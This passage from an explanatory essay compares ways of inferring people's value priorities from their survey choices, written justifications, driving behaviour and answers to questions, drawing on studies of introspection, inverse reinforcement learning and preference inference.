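Under method C, cost-effectiveness ranks first or ties for first for every participant. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the starting matrix, in which cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options. Every point a participant assigns counts towards it, so no other value can score higher.

The matrix also fixes other parts of the order. Cooperation is relevant to every option that leadership is relevant to, and also to becoming a major supplier, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above landscape. Method C can produce only five of the 120 possible rankings of five values without ties, however a person divides the points.

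The two most popular options, in which the municipality leads or residents do it themselves, are relevant to all five values, so points given to them raise every value's score equally and don't affect the ranking. These two options received more than half of all the points. If a resident gave all 100 points to the municipality option, all five values would be tied.

The values tie because the matrix contains only ones and zeros, so the 349 mentions of leadership under the municipality option count the same as the 35 mentions of self-determination. A matrix of shares would keep the difference. Leadership accounts for 349 of the 604 mentions under that option, or 58%, so the resident who gave everything to the municipality would score 58 for leadership, 15 for cost-effectiveness, 13 for cooperation, 8 for landscape and 6 for self-determination. These scores are still a guess from other people's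 reasons, but a much better one than a tie. Liscio and colleagues also recommend exploring alternatives to a binary matrix, such as one that compares every pair of values.

Method C is the baseline for the other methods in the experiment. If it performs badly, the cause may be the matrix more than the choices.

### What two evaluators thought

To test the methods, Liscio and colleagues recruited two evaluators who knew the survey and were familiar with values, but did not know how the methods worked. The evaluators read the points and justifications of a sample of participants. For up to four pairs of values per participant, they judged which value the participant ranked higher or whether the two were equal, or said they did not know.

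The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after Liscio and colleagues discarded the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same participant in 269 cases, and they agreed in 122 of these (45%). Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 27%, which gives a kappa of 0.247. Ranking someone else's values is therefore hard even for people who can see all the evidence.

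Liscio reports how often each method gave the same answer as the evaluators.

| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | The 122 comparisons on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (choices) | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| M (justifications) | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| TB | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| MC | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| MO | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| MO, MC, TB combined | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% |

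The main result is that the combination matched the agreed judgments 2.64 times as often as choices alone (87 matches against 33). But method M had 84 matches, so adding the choices to the justifications gained only three comparisons out of 122. If two equally good methods differ on only three comparisons, all three will favour the same method a quarter of the time, and a lead of three is even more likely if they differ on more. Liscio and colleagues also tried the order MC, MO, TB and kept whichever order did better, which alone may explain the lead. They describe the gain as slight and say that other data would have to confirm it.

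The evaluators saw only pairs on which the methods' rankings diverged. This left out the easy cases, so none of the percentages is a general accuracy rate. Picking one of the three answers at random would have matched a third of the judgments, more than method C did.

Ties were part of C's problem. TB changes only the ties, and it raised the number of matches from 33 to 54, so C must have tied at least 21 of the 122 pairs where the evaluators saw a clear order. MO did slightly worse than C, probably because it takes points away from the values people mention.

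The more serious doubt is that the evaluators had read the justifications. A sentence about keeping the view is easy to interpret as a judgment about landscape, while hardly anyone can work out what six numbers imply about five values. The evaluators may well have followed the same rule as method M and ranked whatever the participant mentioned above whatever they did not. If so, the experiment shows that M imitates how people read justifications, which is weak evidence of what the participants valued. Liscio and colleagues accept that third-party judgments limit the validity of their results, and say that consulting the participants themselves would be most effective. An easier check would be to show some evaluators only the points and others only the text, to see how much the result depends on the text.

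Methods with similar scores can also produce very different rankings. Averaged over all participants, M ranks leadership first and the combination ranks it fourth, although fourth is not reliably different from third or fifth. A council that wanted to know whether residents care most about leadership would get opposite answers from the two methods, even though they agree with the evaluators almost equally well.

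The figures also differ between versions, so the exact size of the improvement is unreliable. Siebert and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.31 instead of 2.64. Their matrix had a 1 for cooperation under large-scale sites, although the 17 mentions of cooperation fall short of the threshold, and their average combined ranking put self-determination last instead of third.

The combination was no improvement for the 500 residents who wrote no justification, because it gives them the same ranking as method C, with cost-effectiveness at the top.

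Finally, the test used value labels assigned by people. Liscio and colleagues also trained a language model to label the justifications, and it reached a micro F1 of 0.64. When its labels replaced the human ones, the combined rankings changed on average by slightly less than the equivalent of reversing one pair in ten. The change would probably be larger on new text, because the model had seen these justifications in training.

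### Why a justification might reveal a ranking

Liscio and colleagues base their case for justifications partly on the evaluators, but mainly on Scheffler's view, from the opening essay of *Equality and Tradition*, that people treat what they value as a source of reasons when they deliberate, so those values should appear when they explain a choice.

Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with a social media user named Alice. If Alice values online privacy, she should bring it up when friends discuss people who share sensitive pictures carelessly. If she never sees privacy as relevant to what she should do, she probably doesn't value it. Even if she does value privacy, she may post a photo from her conference talk because she puts social recognition ahead of it on that occasion.

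The example makes a good case that Alice's words show whether she values privacy at all. The methods also need her words to show where privacy ranks, and the example doesn't support that, since Alice treats privacy as a reason but gives recognition more weight. Method M would count her mentions of privacy and rank it first. Getting a ranking from Scheffler's view requires also assuming that people write down the values they considered and mention the more important ones more often.

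Both additions are doubtful in a survey. People write a line or two and leave out what seems obvious. The number of mentions also depends on how many options a person explains. Someone who gives the same reason for four options mentions that value four times, while someone who cares just as much but explains only one option mentions it once.

### Reasons that people make up afterwards

People may also not know why they chose as they did, an objection familiar from Haidt's work on moral choices. Long before Haidt, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made a broader case about judgments and choices of all kinds in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argue that people explain their behaviour by consulting a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by introspection, and would give much the same answer about somebody else.

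Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In a study by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a calm, fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but when asked, they showed no sign of feeling less afraid. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had written freely moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change.

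If this happens with values, an agent that gives more weight to what people say than to what they do will sometimes make its estimate worse. For example, a household might gradually start buying the cheapest food but still sincerely say that animal welfare comes first.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the causes of their behavior accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and is also a plausible cause. Cost in an energy survey meets both conditions, so residents who were moved by cost will probably say so. But others may give cost as their reason because it sounds sensible, when the real cause was habit or dislike of the council. A program that labels values cannot tell the two groups apart.

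### Evidence that people know what they weigh

The best recent counterevidence is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reports. The correlation for an average participant was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

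About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. After reading a description of the studies, 147 decision scientists guessed a correlation of 0.44 on average.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether people infer their own reasons as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants knew something that an outsider could not work out from their choices. This is evidence against the strong version of Nisbett and Wilson's view, and another reason to be wary of using two evaluators to judge what a survey participant values.

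However, the results do not transfer directly to values. Kitchen quality was on the screen in every trial, whereas self-determination is an abstraction that a resident may never have thought about. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire or ability test reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who consider themselves introspective are no more reliable than others, so an agent cannot tell in advance whose reasons to trust.

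Participants gave their weights as numbers on a scale rather than writing free text for someone else to label, so the study supports asking people directly, straight after a set of real choices, at least as much as it supports counting the values in their justifications. Liscio and colleagues avoid direct questions about values, citing criticism that value questionnaires are incomplete and insensitive to context. The criticism about context is weaker when the questions are about choices the person has just made.

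Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of participants chose by weighing all the attributes and adding them up. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Method C adds up points the same way for everyone, so it may estimate the wrong ranking for people who use shortcuts, even if its matrix is right.

### When people do not act on what they say

Even if people knew their own reasons accurately, their words and choices would sometimes conflict. Liscio and colleagues mention the value-action gap, in which people sincerely profess a value but do not act on it. Suppose a resident writes warmly about sustainability but keeps an old gas boiler. Sustainability could still rank high if the resident lacks the money for a heat pump, rents the house, or keeps putting the decision off. Or the resident may care more about comfort and find sustainability easier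 to write about.

The energy survey does not help decide between these explanations, because residents who gave 30 points to an option lost only the chance to give those points to another, and they lost nothing by writing a sentence. To test the gap, a study would need to compare justifications with purchases or other choices that have a price.

Liscio and colleagues want the agent to talk to the participant when their choice and justification conflict. Once the participant has confirmed that the agent read the justification correctly, the agent can invite them to reflect, and they may change the choice or add another reason. The agent still needs a ranking until the participant replies, and MC provides one by favouring the justification over the choice.

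### How far the authors' reply goes

Liscio and colleagues reply to Haidt that they want to support public participation, not to model individual moral decisions. This is a good answer for a council, which has to defend its policy with reasons and can respond to the reasons residents give even if intuition produced their choices. Residents can also reasonably expect the council to take them at their word.

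But if we accept this reply, the ranking now describes the reasons people are willing to give in public, which may not predict what they will choose next. An agent that shops or signs contracts for someone needs to know both the reasons they give and the choices they are likely to make. The reply also doesn't justify how the methods treat silence. MC removes the values a person left out on the assumption that they were irrelevant to the choice, and this doesn't follow even if every stated reason deserves full respect.

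Liscio later suggests letting people decide how strongly an agent should prioritize their justifications over their choices, because this depends on the person and the context. MC could support such a setting by replacing a 1 with 1 − λ instead of 0, where λ runs from 0 (ignore the justification) to 1 (the original MC).

For the resident who gave only one justification, about leadership, cost-effectiveness would then score 100 − 30λ and cooperation 80 − 30λ, while the other scores stay at 70, 60 and 30. Cooperation falls below landscape once λ passes one third, and below leadership once it passes two thirds. At λ = 0.5, the ranking is

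cost-effectiveness ≻ landscape ≻ cooperation ≻ leadership ≻ self-determination.

The starting value for λ should depend on whether the choices or the justifications are better evidence. It should be high for a resident who divided the points once, at no cost, and wrote a careful paragraph about each option, and low for a household whose agent has seen hundreds of paid grocery orders but only three hurried comments.

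## Estimating value weights from behaviour alone

A navigation app records which roads a driver takes but rarely records why. The 500 residents who wrote nothing in the energy survey also made choices without giving reasons. Method C relied on a matrix of ones and zeros, whereas inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning use measured effects, such as minutes and litres of fuel, to estimate the weights that make a person's whole record of choices likely.

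### Fitting rewards to choices and comparisons

Ng and Russell's first method was to find a reward function under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a fixed margin. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method suits people poorly because their behaviour is noisy and sometimes bad, and any list of features leaves out something they cared about.

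Most later methods assume that people usually choose the better option, but not always. They add one number, β, to the logistic formula used for pooled feedback, so the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

where U is an option's overall score and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is 0, the person might as well toss a coin. If A is better by 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.

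Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from whole trips, treating the chance of taking a route as proportional to e^(βU). A program starts with a guess at the weights, works out how often a driver with those weights would use each stretch of road, and compares this with how often the real driver used it. If the driver takes the coast road more often than predicted, the program raises the weights of the values on which the coast road scores well. It repeats this until the predicted and actual counts match.

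Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits the reward function to comparisons between trips, much as training on pooled feedback uses comparisons between answers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that comparisons can contain information that behaviour lacks. If a driver always takes road a when b and c are also open, every reward function that ranks a first fits the record, so the record doesn't show whether b is better than c.

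### A separate reward for each value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the shared grounding function and personal weights from their earlier architecture for route planning. The weights no longer vary with context, and the program learns them from the driver's behaviour instead of the driver's comparisons.

Every stretch of road has a reward vector with one entry for each value, such as minus the travel time for efficiency and minus the fuel used for sustainability. Adding up the vectors along a route gives the route's score on each value, and the driver's weights combine those scores as before.

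The program again learns the grounding function first, from experts' comparisons on one value at a time. The experts now also say how much better one trip is than the other, as a number y between 0 and 1. If the trips score A(τ) and A(τ′) on that value,

y = e^A(τ) / (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′)).

In the paper's running example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Comparing the city route with the highway route gives y = 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability.

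The amounts matter because the agent will later use the weights to trade one value against another. If it knew only that the highway is greener, it could not tell whether the fuel saved makes up for the time lost. Since ln(y / (1 − y)) equals the difference between the two scores, a chain of comparisons linking all the trips determines every score, up to the same constant added to all of them. This constant has no effect on choices. If a score is a simple weighted sum of p features, p + 1 well-chosen trips can in theory be enough to find the weights.

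Real experts would struggle to give a figure as precise as 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each trip on a scale and the program could put the ratings into the formula. But the result would then depend on the scale. A one-point gap always gives 0.73, but the same two trips might be two points apart on a longer scale, which gives 0.88.

With the grounding function fixed, the program fits the person's weights to their behaviour by matching counts. Nobody has to ask the driver anything.

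### How three choices bound the weights

Let w be a driver's weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on sustainability. The first trip below uses the paper's example, and the other two are made up.

| Trip | Scores of the route taken (efficiency, sustainability) | Scores of the route rejected | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1, −1.2 | −1.8, −2.0 | w < 0.73 |
| 2 | −1.0, −1.5 | −1.6, −1.1 | w > 0.40 |
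| 3 | −2.0, −1.9 | −2.4, −1.3 | w > 0.60 |

On the first trip, the driver gave up 0.3 of efficiency to gain 0.8 of sustainability. If the driver always picks the better route, then 0.8(1 − w) > 0.3w, so w, the weight on efficiency, is below 8/11, or about 0.73. The third trip puts w above 0.60. Any w between these bounds fits all three choices and gives efficiency more weight than sustainability.

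That ranking depends on the units, however. If the program measures fuel in a unit four times as large, all the sustainability scores shrink to a quarter of their size. The same three choices then put w between 0.27 and 0.40, and sustainability comes first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn of this problem with the weights, and in their road experiment they divide each feature by the cost of the most expensive path. An agent needs some such scaling before it can rank values by their weights. For example, it could score the worst available route 0 and the best 1 on every value, so that each weight shows how much the driver cares about the full difference between them.

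If the driver sometimes makes mistakes, each choice makes some values of w more likely than others instead of setting strict bounds. With β = 20, a driver whose w is 2/3 takes the highway on the first trip 79% of the time, and one whose w is 0.8 takes it 17% of the time. Seeing the highway chosen once therefore multiplies the odds of 2/3 over 0.8 by almost five. With β = 1, the same choice raises those odds by only about 8%.

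The agent doesn't know β either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong guess about how random a person's choices are amounts to rescaling the reward. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so the weights keep the same proportions. This holds only for random error that affects all choices alike.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

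Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has seven possible actions and can face 1,200 possible situations. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. Evacuating people when the fire is intense and the building unfamiliar serves proximity but not professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter.

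The program learned the grounding function from 10,000 compared pairs of action sequences. It then correctly judged which of two new sequences was better at least 98.7% of the time, for various fixed weights. Next it estimated the weights of six simulated firefighters, who ranged from caring only about proximity to caring only about professionalism. The estimates were within 0.002 of the true weights.

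The second simulation uses 714 stretches of road from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (fuel), comfort (lower on faster roads) and efficiency (time). After 7,000 comparisons for each value, the learned grounding function ranked every test pair correctly. The program also reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers exactly, but it often got their weights wrong. The table shows averages over ten runs for five of the drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

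| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of random trips ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The errors arise because sustainability and efficiency are correlated. Cars in this simulation use less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too. A driver who takes it could care about either. In the extreme case where every road's sustainability score is k times its efficiency score, the total is

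w_s × k × efficiency + w_e × efficiency = (k × w_s + w_e) × efficiency,

and behaviour can reveal only the sum in brackets. In the milder case, the only informative choices are those where the two values conflict, as they did on all three trips in the worked example. More trips on roads where the values agree add nothing.

On average, the learned weights kept the right order for every driver with unequal weights, so a ranking may be right even when the weights are wrong. But the first driver in the table has a true weight of 0 for sustainability and a learned weight of 0.148. This error does no harm as long as fuel use and travel time rise and fall together. Suppose, though, that a new option scores 1 higher than an existing one on sustainability, 0.25 lower on efficiency and the same on comfort. The new option is worse under the true weights (−0.67 × 0.25 ≈ −0.17) but better under the learned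 weights (0.148 − 0.447 × 0.25 ≈ +0.04).

These results show that the program can recover weights from agents whose behaviour fits its model. The simulated drivers maximise a weighted sum of exactly the three values on the list, and the firefighters differ only by adding random noise. The program also worked from each agent's complete policy (what it would do in every situation), whereas a real app would have only a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a similar framework on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences like these.

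### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Observing the right choices can solve the problem of correlated values, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that no amount of behaviour can solve. An agent that watches a person has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the agent could predict the person perfectly in every situation, many combinations of reward function and planner would fit the behaviour.

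Take a driver who chooses the motorway over the country road.

| Reward for motorway | Reward for country road | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Picks the option with the highest reward | Motorway |
| −1 | +1 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Motorway |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the motorway whatever the rewards are | Motorway |

The second row reverses both the driver's wants and their planning, and the two reversals cancel out. This holds for any reward function R and planner p. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R in every situation. More observation of the driver therefore would not show which row is right, and an agent that settled on the wrong one would send the driver down the road they like least.

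*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the paper, compares this to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and either one works equally well for making predictions. But an agent that wants to help a person has to choose between accounts of that person's values, and the choice matters a great deal even when the accounts predict the same behaviour.

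Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. The explanation that the person would act the same way whatever the rewards are is among the simplest, since it contains only the behaviour.

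They also argue that the explanation we would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to specify how large each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

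The paper's poker example is less artificial than a driver who plans backwards. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who can beat her only with four tens, has been betting confidently. Alice calls, and either of two opposite aims could explain why. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

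We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand. But we would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows, which does not come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that humans must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want.

Their result means that a good fit to behaviour is poor evidence for the weights, though it doesn't make value inference hopeless. Maximum entropy methods will always find some reward function that fits, provided the person has some chance of taking each action. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), that function need not be the person's own. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rule out backward planning by assuming that people choose rationally, and they also assume that nobody gives a value a negative weight.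 Few people would object to either assumption about a driver. But drivers can still make more ordinary mistakes, such as caring about the climate and wrongly believing that the motorway saves fuel.

### Modelling the mistakes people make

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to model the mistakes people make and infer their preferences and mistakes together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1 / (1 + kd) of its full worth, where k measures the strength of the bias.

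A simplified version of their main example shows how this changes the inference. A donut is worth 6 to Alice, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and k is 1. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five, so the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and she sets off for the café. Her path takes her past the donut shop. At its door, the donut counts for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, counts for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes into the donut shop.

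An agent that assumed Alice plans consistently would conclude either that she prefers donuts or that her detour was noise. An agent that allows for her bias can infer more from her path. If the donut is worth 6 to her, the café must be worth between 9 and 18, because she would not have set off for it if it were worth less, and would not have stopped for the donut if it were worth more. She therefore prefers the café, although she never reached it.

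The full model uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the person's path, how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels is. It also allows for people who foresee their own weakness and take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations of such paths after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the second, 31 people explained one path in their own words and 40 explained another, without knowing what the character believed or liked. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the people, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more plausible than temptation.

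In the third experiment, 50 people saw a character eat at the donut shop twice and at the café once, the last time by a roundabout route. The model gave a probability of 59% that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed, although a simple count of visits favours the donut shop. But that is 27 people against 23, close to an even split, so the experiment shows mainly that people found the question hard. The characters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether people's answers were right. Evans and colleagues want better standards than human judgment.

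A model of human error can correct only for the errors it includes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example in which drivers have to avoid cones and parked cars. It compares a model of what the drivers notice with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes they notice everything. The standard method can account for the drivers' paths by adding a reward for driving over patches of ice, so it may mistake a lapse of attention for a preference for driving on ice.

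*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, instead of choosing an error model. The program can learn any systematic error that appears in the examples. For human values, though, someone would first have to establish what the people in the examples really wanted, which is the problem value inference is meant to solve.

Small errors in a person's behaviour do limited damage. If a reward function close to the person's own would explain their behaviour exactly, the method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a function that does about as well in new settings as the person would. The main danger is a large, repeated bias. When a smoker wants to quit but keeps smoking, for example, each extra day of observation makes the agent more confident in a wrong estimate of what they value.

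### Adding evidence other than actions

The agent could also ask the driver to explain the choice. If the driver says, "I thought the motorway used less fuel", the agent can tell that the driver was mistaken about fuel use, not indifferent to it. Justifications are useful as extra evidence partly because of cases like this.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to language, because speaking is also an action. A driver who planned backwards in everything would also say the opposite of what they meant. Justifications help because most of us readily assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is easier to defend than a precise figure for someone's discount rate, though people may not know their own reasons.

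Armstrong and Mindermann consider examining the decision-maker's internal workings instead. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from her code whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to be sure that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning. A human brain has no labelled variables.

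### How people infer one another's values

People solve a version of this problem whenever they decide whom to trust. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how they do it in a game where one player, the chooser, picks between two ways of paying both players. The other player can only accept. This removes bargaining and retaliation, but a choice can still have several motives. A simple version of the chooser's score for an option is

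U = s × own + a × other − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0),

where s is self-interest, a is altruism, e is envy (dislike of being behind) and g is guilt (dislike of being ahead).

Suppose a chooser with s = 1 picks 3 points each over 5 for themselves and 1 for the other player. That choice fits any weights with a + 2g > 1, so the chooser may be very generous or may dislike being ahead. To tell these motives apart, the agent can look at a second choice, between 3 points each and 3 for the chooser with 5 for the other player. An altruist without envy gives the other player 5, while someone moved only by guilt has no reason to prefer that option. As with the roads, the agent needs choices in which the motives conflict.

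In Stanley and colleagues' first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters play and predicted their next choices. The characters were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic. The researchers modelled each participant as an observer who assigns probabilities to the possible weights a character gives self-interest and altruism, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule after every choice.

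This model fitted the predictions much better than any of over 15,000 alternatives that sort characters into a few fixed types. Its error score was 5,811, against about 8,470 for the best alternative. Over 160 predictions per person, this means the Bayesian model typically gave a participant's actual answer a probability of 65%, and the best alternative 53%. Two other models, one that never learned and one that used only the last choice, scored 10,684 and 12,058. Both did worse than a coin toss would have, so beating them proves little. The comparison with fixed types is better evidence that people track others' motives as matters of degree.

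In the second experiment, 73 students played one another, taking turns choosing and predicting, with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for the players' scores and chose one with seven parameters: the four weights above and three exponents that let the effect of a payoff grow faster or slower than its size.

| Weight | Average among choosers | Average that predictors expected at the start |
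|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors correctly expected people to care most about their own payoff, but they also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, when in fact people minded being ahead more. Predictors' expectations had no clear relation to their own weights, so they were not simply assuming that others were like themselves. Stanley and colleagues also report that choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other player's. That figure covers only 30 people, because it leaves out those with negative weights, including the third of choosers who seemed to want the other player to get less. The players could also meet again, so some apparent generosity may have been meant to bring a later return.

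Stanley and colleagues simulated choosers with known parameters, had each make 60 choices, and checked how well their program recovered the parameters. The true and estimated values correlated at 0.97 with one parameter, but the average correlation fell to 0.63 with seven and 0.44 with nine. In the seven-parameter formula, the program recovered altruism (0.86) and self-interest (0.83) well, guilt less well (0.60), and two of the exponents poorly (0.39 and 0.37).

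These conditions were favourable because the payoffs were exact and varied at random, and the choosers followed the formula that the program was fitting. A household's grocery orders meet none of these conditions, and the agent must also estimate how each product scores on animal welfare or health. After 60 orders, it might reasonably estimate two or three weights from behaviour and take the rest from the household's value profile.

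## Choosing which questions to ask and when to stop

An agent that only watches has to wait until its user happens to make an informative choice. The driver in the earlier example made three, which left the weight w on efficiency somewhere between 0.60 and 0.73. The agent could narrow this range by asking whether the driver would take a route that scores 0.3 higher on efficiency but 0.6 lower on sustainability. A driver who always picks the better route by their own weights would say yes only if 0.3w > 0.6(1 − w), which means w is above 0.67. Either answer rules out about half of the remaining range.

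Answering questions takes time, and Liscio and colleagues warn that the extra effort may put people off taking part in a survey. An agent therefore has to choose its questions carefully and needs a rule for when to stop.

### Questions about a choice just made

An agent should ask about particular choices, as Liscio and colleagues advise in their 2023 paper. The grocery agent would ask "Why did you swap the cheap chicken for free-range on Saturday?" rather than "How important is animal welfare to you compared with price?"

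In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on the values of Sri Lankan society, many respondents chose answers such as "not very important" when asked directly how important "political freedom" was. They endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation in which it was at stake. *LKValues* reports this without measurements and attributes the low direct ratings to unfamiliarity with the term, not rejection of the value. That is plausible, but a vivid scenario can also push people towards agreeing, and the pilot doesn't separate the two explanations.

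The agent can still ask directly about a concrete choice, as in "How much did the price matter on Saturday?", because Morris and colleagues' participants could usually say what they had weighed in a choice they had just made. But the agent should ask "Why?" first, because asking whether animal welfare was the reason suggests an answer that the user may accept.

The drawback of concrete questions is that each answer tells the agent little about other situations. If a person bought chicken on Saturday because they were having guests, that reason may not apply on Tuesday.

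### Reflection and discussion with others

Liscio and colleagues also describe two ways to help people become aware of their own priorities. In self-reflection, the agent bases its questions on what the person has done and what it has inferred from that. Amber's agent, for example, might ask why she voted for a particular COVID-19 regulation and show her the values it found in her arguments. In deliberation, people discover their priorities by talking with others who rank values differently. Liscio and colleagues admit that unmoderated online discussions are often polarised and leave people out. Human moderators improve these discussions, but there are too few of them for large groups, so the researchers suggest that artificial agents could do some of the moderating.

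The evidence for self-reflection and deliberation is thin. The support cited for self-reflection is a 2019 study by Lim and colleagues, in which reflecting on values raised awareness and changed some perspectives among people with chronic health conditions. The support for deliberation consists of arguments and references, with no measurements of whether people's rankings become more accurate.

It is also unclear what "more accurate" would mean here. Someone whose priorities look different after a discussion may have discovered what they already cared about or been persuaded to change their values. Liscio and colleagues mention a model by Kenter and colleagues in which people form their values through deliberation. If that model is right, the discussion produces a new ranking, which the agent can't use to correct its reading of older choices.

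A recent experiment shows how easily a conversation can change people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. They did this in three rounds, each with a different dilemma, and after each round they filled in a third of the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots' instructions named no values and told them to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

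Participants who had chatted put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from higher scores for values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the third round, which involved no AI. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict who shifted. The chat groups took about four minutes longer on the second round, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

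Rahman and colleagues also cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's value priorities, with small to medium effects. The effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later.

If an agent talks a decision through with its user before recording how they rank their values, the ranking may reflect a passing effect of the conversation. The agent should ask for the user's choice and reason before any discussion, and check on another day whether any change has lasted.

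### Questioning people whose choices and reasons disagree

A survey team with hundreds of participants has to decide whom to question first. Liscio and colleagues propose a "disambiguation strategy" that starts with the people whose choices suggest a value ranking most different from the one their justifications suggest. A large difference may mean that the classifier mislabeled what the person wrote. The person can then correct the labels, and the team can use the corrections to train the classifier for everyone else. This is a form of active learning, which means choosing the examples to label next so that a model improves with few labels.

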